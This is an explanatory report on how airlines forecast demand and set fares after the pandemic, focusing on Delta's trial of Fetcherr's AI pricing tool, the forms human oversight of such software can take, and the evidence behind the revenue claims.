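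As a simplified example, suppose an airline forecasts four bookings on a flight this week and receives two. If the forecast is correct and customers book independently, a result that low happens about 24 percent of the time, so it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. If ten similar flights together receive 20 bookings instead of the 40 forecast, the chance of a total that low is about one in 2,700, and the forecast is almost certainly wrong.

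Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues tested the detector in simulations, where it identified rises and falls in both the number of customers and what they would pay. It would be more useful for noticing that demand had returned in one group of markets, or for smaller shocks such as a competitor's arrival, than for noticing the pandemic in April 2020, which was obvious without it. An analyst would still have to find the cause of a change and judge how long it would last.

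### Going back to automatic forecasts

Amadeus built a second tool, Active Forecast Adjustment, to update a forecast using a few months of sales. It keeps the patterns that probably survived the pandemic, such as the difference between Fridays and Tuesdays, and continually corrects those that probably changed, such as total demand, booking times and willingness to pay.

If the tool forecasts 200 bookings across a market in a week and the airline receives 80, it can cut forecasts for all future departures to 40 percent of their original level while keeping the weekly pattern. A Friday forecast of 50 becomes 20, and a Tuesday forecast of 20 becomes 8. Amadeus promoted the tool by claiming that a 10 percent improvement in forecast accuracy can raise revenue by 1 percent, but the study it cited found this only for errors in price elasticity.

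Other airlines looked for information outside their booking records. Garrow, Lurkin and Marla (2022), in *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery*, report that Lufthansa added case numbers and vaccination rates to its forecasts, while Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security. Alaska found that searches for "vaccine appointment" helped predict bookings a week later. In a Sabre test on the 250 largest North American markets, adding flight search data reduced the average error from 17.7 to 6.3 percent. These forecasts were for the size of whole markets, which is easier to predict than demand for one fare class on one flight.

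Air Canada used machine learning to advise its analysts. A program compared its forecast with the traditional one, identified where they differed most and suggested a correction, such as raising demand for Monday flights two to three weeks before departure. The analyst could accept, change or ignore the suggestion. On pre-pandemic data, the method improved accuracy by more than 25 percent on average across 60 pairs of cities. For the pandemic, the airline added artificial data representing different speeds of recovery.

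Air Canada planned to end manual control of its no-show forecasts and return to historical data once the forecasts from those data had become consistent and stable. It planned to do the same for demand, one market at a time. INFORMS's account gives no thresholds for consistency or stability. An airline can test the automatic forecasts by running them in the background and comparing them with actual results. This is fairly easy for no-shows but harder for demand, because an analyst who closes a cheap fare class also reduces the bookings that the airline would use to check the forecast.

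## Automation and human control since 2020

Airlines resumed automating after the pandemic, and some have extended automation from booking limits to fares. The best-documented case is Delta Air Lines, which by July 2025 was using a tool from Fetcherr, an Israeli company founded in 2019, to price about 3 percent of its domestic fares. The airlines and Fetcherr say people still supervise such software, but they have published almost nothing about how often anyone overrides it.

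Automating fares is a big step because, although software has set most booking limits since the 1980s, a person still had to approve fare changes at most airlines in 1997. Recent press coverage tends to omit this history. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that AI is replacing analysts' rules of thumb, such as raising fares by 20 percent once a flight is a quarter full. Some airlines may have set fares that way, but optimizers had already been closing cheap classes on busy flights for decades.

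### United's plans after the pandemic

United Airlines turned off some of its forecasts in 2020, but in slides from May 2022 it wrote that the pandemic would "refine (but not revolutionize)" its earlier plans, which included continuous pricing, forecasting and optimization.

The slides use a sample market with nine fares from $50 to $600, including one at $250 and one at $300. Suppose the next seat is worth $260. The airline closes the $250 class, so the cheapest ticket left costs $300. A customer who would have paid $280 doesn't buy, though a sale at that price would have left the airline $20 better off. With continuous pricing, the airline could have quoted $275.

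Continuous pricing also changes what an analyst can do by hand. Closing the $250 class is a crude correction but easy to understand. When any price is possible, the analyst has to decide how much more to charge and then either change the estimate of what the seat is worth or set a minimum price.

United had another reason to automate. In the slides, the same nine fares become 28 prices once the airline adds basic economy, flexible tickets and upgrades. Nobody could maintain that many prices by hand for every market and departure date.

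The airline also wanted to forecast demand at a higher level and then break that forecast down. In 2016, almost all of its forecasts were for less than one passenger, and it is very hard to tell whether a forecast of 0.3 passengers is wrong. A thousand such forecasts add up to 300 passengers, with a standard deviation of about 17 if customers book independently. If only 240 people book, demand has almost certainly fallen. An analyst could then correct all thousand forecasts with one change, but a mistaken change would also affect all of them.

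These were plans, and the slides give no dates for carrying them out. They also still show analysts' adjustments going into the system.

### What Fetcherr's tool does at Delta

Delta introduced the tool to investors in November 2024. According to PaxEx.Aero, an aviation technology site, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said the airline generally matched competitors' fares because it didn't know how much more customers would pay to fly Delta in each market. The tool could test this with small increases. Hauenstein's example was adding $20 to the fare to Tokyo, then perhaps $40, to see whether Delta lost market share.

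Suppose 1,000 people would pay $900 for that flight. Raising the fare to $920 increases revenue if fewer than 22 of them go elsewhere. Even if customers book independently, Delta would need about 33,000 bookings at each price for an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss that small. A route with 250 passengers a day would take more than four months at each price to reach that number. The tool can gather enough data sooner by combining markets, but a result for 50 markets may be wrong for Tokyo.

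The field experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides independent evidence that this kind of test can raise revenue. An airline increased its revenue by charging 5 percent more on its better itineraries instead of matching rivals' lowest fares. Any airline that stops matching fares automatically may therefore get some of the gain that Delta hopes to get from AI.

Fetcherr calls its software a large market model. Aviation Week's *Generative AI ‘Super Analyst’ May Change How Airlines Set Prices*, from early 2025, lists airline schedules, seat inventory, weather and financial market data among the model's inputs. Jackson (2025), in *Delta Uses AI to Set Personalised Prices for Some Flights*, adds that the model trains on Delta's own data, including past bookings. The tool forecasts demand and recommends prices, but these accounts don't explain how it uses the forecasts to set the recommended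 prices. PaxEx.Aero doubted that the tool was generative AI and thought it closer to ordinary machine learning.

In a July 2025 letter describing the system to three senators, Delta (2025) wrote that it still published its fares several times a day through ATPCO, the company that distributes fares for airlines. The system was therefore helping Delta choose which fares to publish, and had not replaced its fare classes with a separate price for each request.

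Hauenstein's long-term goal was to combine pricing and revenue management into one process, called offer management, that would calculate a single price for each request. This would remove the conflicts that Hortaçsu and colleagues found between departments, but it would also remove a point where people in one department can catch the other's mistakes.

### How much of Delta the tool prices

The tool priced about 1 percent of Delta's network in November 2024 and about 3 percent of its domestic network in July 2025. Delta aimed to reach 20 percent by the end of 2025, which would have required the share to grow nearly sevenfold in less than six months, after tripling in the previous eight.

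In AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*, Hauenstein called the 20 percent "a goal", said that Delta could report the actual numbers later, and said the tool was in a heavy testing phase. Delta does not appear to have published the share it reached. The prepared remarks in Delta's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), held on January 13, did not mention Fetcherr. Hauenstein retired the following month. Joe Esposito, who took over Delta's commercial strategy, said on the call that the airline's strategies were not changing.

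It also isn't clear what the percentages measure. Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025) refers to 3 percent of domestic fares, and PhocusWire, a travel technology publication, to 3 percent of the domestic network. These could be very different, since a tool that set one in ten fares on 30 percent of routes would price 3 percent of all fares.

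The most recent statements suggest that Delta was still far from fully automating revenue management in the summer of 2026. *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026), a travel blog post, quotes chief executive Ed Bastian as saying on an August podcast that Delta used only a small fraction of its data, including its revenue management data, and that much of its technology was backward-looking. He also spoke of making better decisions about "different buckets", an industry term for fare classes, so Delta was probably still using them.

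### "Super analyst" or assistant

Hauenstein told investors that the tool was a "super analyst" working 24 hours a day, and that Fetcherr was already pricing part of the network. Eight months later, Delta told the senators that the tool only gave information to its analysts, who "oversee and fine-tune" the recommendations.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since Hauenstein was mostly describing Delta's goals and the letter described a pilot program. But Delta also had reason to stress different things to investors, who wanted to hear about higher revenue, and to the senators, who worried that a machine would charge each customer as much as possible.

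The two descriptions are hardest to reconcile on speed. If analysts must approve every price, changes recommended overnight can't take effect until they review them in the morning. Delta also told the senators that it had tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. If the tool handled 3 percent of just 10 million fares and recommended one change a day to each, analysts would have 300,000 recommendations to check. At ten seconds each, that would take 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 104 people. At 20 percent, it would take almost 700 people.

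Delta could make the job manageable by having analysts approve changes in batches or review only the largest ones, but Delta doesn't say in its letter whether they do. A Delta spokesperson told Fortune that the airline had "strict safeguards" but did not immediately answer when asked whether these were human or automated (Ivanova, 2025, *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI*).

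### Approving, overruling and setting bounds

"Human oversight" can mean at least three things: analysts approve each recommendation before it takes effect, they overrule the system afterwards, or they set goals and limits and leave individual prices to the software.

Suppose a tool mistakenly cuts a fare from $400 to $160, and ten people a day who would have paid $400 buy the cheaper ticket. The airline loses $2,400 a day. An analyst who has to approve the change can prevent the whole loss. If analysts check prices only after they go on sale, the losses continue until they notice the mistake. If analysts have set a minimum price of $300, the tool can cut the fare only that far, and the airline loses $1,000 a day.

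Requiring an analyst's approval loses revenue when the tool is right. For example, a rival might cancel its flights one evening, and the tool might correctly recommend raising a $160 fare to $400. If ten customers buy at the old price before an analyst arrives in the morning, the airline loses $2,400. If the tool could raise the fare without approval, the airline would lose nothing, or $1,000 if the tool's maximum price were $300.

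Virgin Atlantic gave the clearest account of its arrangement. Chris Wilkinson, who runs its pricing and revenue management, said on a podcast hosted by Fetcherr that the AI's recommendations went to market without human review, and that staff studied the results afterwards to understand what the system had done. Fetcherr's chief executive told Aviation Week that analysts can always overrule the AI. That could be true under all three arrangements, and analysts may not have time to do it.

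| Airline | Date of evidence | What people do | Arrangement it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France | 2018 | Check prices generated by algorithms before seat optimization | Approval |
| Air Canada | 2021 | Accept, change or ignore suggested forecast corrections | Approval |
| United | May 2022 | Adjust an automated system | Overruling |
| Virgin Atlantic | Around early 2025 | Review prices after they go on sale | Overruling |
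| Delta | July 2025 | "Oversee and fine-tune" recommendations in test markets | Approval or overruling |

None of these airlines has clearly moved to the third arrangement, though parts of it are in use. Hauenstein said that Delta was expanding the tool without putting too much revenue at risk at once, which is a limit on the tool as a whole. The European airline that Schütze and colleagues studied let analysts set minimum and maximum bid prices. Such limits also need updating. A maximum fare of $300 that suits an ordinary week will lose money during a trade fair unless someone raises it.

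The Air France and Air Canada evidence is also old enough that either airline may have changed its process. There is even less evidence about other airlines. Katusiime (2026), in *How AI is determining the price of your airline ticket*, reported in September that East African airlines were also using algorithms to make pricing decisions, and asked how much of a price change a human revenue manager still decided.

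### The revenue claims

Fetcherr says its software can raise an airline's revenue by 6 to 9 percent. This would be remarkable, because people commonly quote gains of 2 to 5 percent from installing a basic revenue management system, and airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have had such systems for years. A further 6 percent gain is possible if their fares were badly chosen, but Fetcherr would need to publish a good test to make the claim convincing.

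Virgin Atlantic tested Fetcherr on half of a route, kept its existing systems and processes on the other half, and compared the two. Wilkinson said the benefit seemed to have grown over time, but the remarks Aviation Week quoted included no figure.

As in Iberia's test, customers could easily move from one half to the other. If the halves were the same size, a shift of 3 percent of the old half's revenue would produce an apparent gain of 6 percent. The test also can't separate the effect of the analysts from that of the software, because the old half had both an older system and analysts correcting it.

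Hauenstein's claim about Delta is even harder to assess. In the fuller version that Aviation Week quoted, he described the tool's early results as "amazingly favorable unit revenues versus the beta". Unit revenue is revenue per seat flown one mile. "The beta" implies a comparison, but Hauenstein did not explain the comparison or give a number.

Delta's published accounts also don't show whether the tool raised revenue. A 6 to 9 percent increase on 3 percent of domestic sales would raise total domestic revenue by about 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and the same increase on 20 percent of sales would raise it by 1.2 to 1.8 percent. Either effect would be difficult to separate from other changes in Delta's total revenue, which grew by 2.3 percent in 2025, a year in which a government shutdown reduced its flights.

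In the August podcast, Bastian suggested that AI could help raise Delta's profit margin from 10 to 15 percent. Leff put the increase at about $3 billion a year, which fits Delta's 2025 revenue of $58.3 billion. Bastian was describing an opportunity over several years that went well beyond seat control, including savings on crews, maintenance and fuel as well as better revenue decisions.

Bryan Terry, a consultant quoted in PYMNTS's *Airlines’ AI-Powered Pricing Could Mean Fewer Cheap Fares*, expected airlines to use these tools to raise prices where they could and cut them on quieter flights to fill seats. Traditional revenue management already does this. Any extra revenue from the new tools will come from better or faster pricing decisions, and a comparison of average fares can't show that.

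### Learning from analysts

An airline might want software to learn from its analysts before automating their work. Hauenstein described Delta's tool as an attempt to determine what prices should be from the inputs an analyst sees. A model trained on past bookings already learns something from analysts, because their overrides helped determine which tickets customers could buy.

A program that learns from booking records may repeat an analyst's decision after the reason for it has gone. Suppose an analyst closes the $160 fare class every March because of a trade fair, and 50 people pay $400. The records show strong high-fare sales in March with the cheap class closed. If the fair moves to another city, a program that has only the dates may keep closing the class, while the analyst would know to leave it open.

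Saving analysts' overrides, especially with the reason for each, would help train a program to make them. But a program that only imitates analysts will copy their mistakes. At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, about half of the upward forecast adjustments went in the wrong direction, and a perfect imitation would repeat those errors. Training the program to predict which overrides raise revenue would be better. To do that, the airline needs some flights on which it deliberately ignored the analyst's overrides. It would need the same experiment to measure how much value analysts add.

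Automation also gradually reduces this source of information. Once prices go straight to the market, as at Virgin Atlantic, analysts spend their time explaining the software's decisions and make fewer of their own. Their explanations may help find faults, but they don't show what price a person would have chosen without seeing the software's price.

### Analysts' jobs and language models

None of these airlines has said how many revenue management analysts it has cut because of AI. According to Leff, United acknowledged the role of AI while reducing its management headcount, but that headcount includes many other office jobs. Leff expects Delta to employ fewer office workers too. Bastian prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and says it will make employees "smarter and better".

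Delta said in its letter that the tool would reduce manual processes and let analysts focus on high-priority tasks. Wilkinson said Virgin Atlantic had not adopted it to cut costs, but that it did change how people worked. Either airline could keep the same number of analysts or let it fall as people leave, and no figures yet show which is happening.

Airlines have mostly used language models outside revenue management. Air France-KLM had about 40 generative AI projects in May 2024. The ones Aviation Week described answered questions from staff and customers, found maintenance parts and sorted passengers' comments, and none set fares or booking limits. Customers may adopt language-model agents before analysts do. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that such agents could already compare airlines' prices and complete a booking. An airline that tests a $20 fare increase may lose customers faster when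 software agents do the shopping.

### Pressure from Congress

The political argument has been mainly about personal data. In a July 2025 letter published on Sen. Mark Warner's website, senators warned that Delta could raise each customer's fare to a personal "pain point". Delta replied that it had never used personal data to set individual prices and had no plans to. In the same reply, it said publicly that analysts oversee the tool.

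In a November 5 letter from the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), 24 members of the House asked whether Delta accepted Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether it adopted any of them automatically, and whether analysts' roles had changed. They also asked what the 20 percent target measured. The answers would help determine which of the three arrangements Delta uses. The members requested a reply by November 18, but Delta does not appear to have published one.

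Rules on personal data would not necessarily keep analysts involved. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reported that the head of Airlines for America, the trade group for most large US carriers, told a House hearing in June that the group would support a ban on using personal information to set prices. The group said none of its members used personal information this way. An airline could obey such a ban and still let software set every fare from aggregated data without anyone checking the results.

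State laws on personalized pricing may not apply to airlines. Leff, a travel writer, argues that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrides them, and that the Department of Transportation, rather than the Federal Trade Commission, has authority over unfair practices by airlines. A court might disagree. But even a state law that did apply would affect analysts' work only if it required a person to review fares, or if an airline decided that human review was the easiest way to show compliance.
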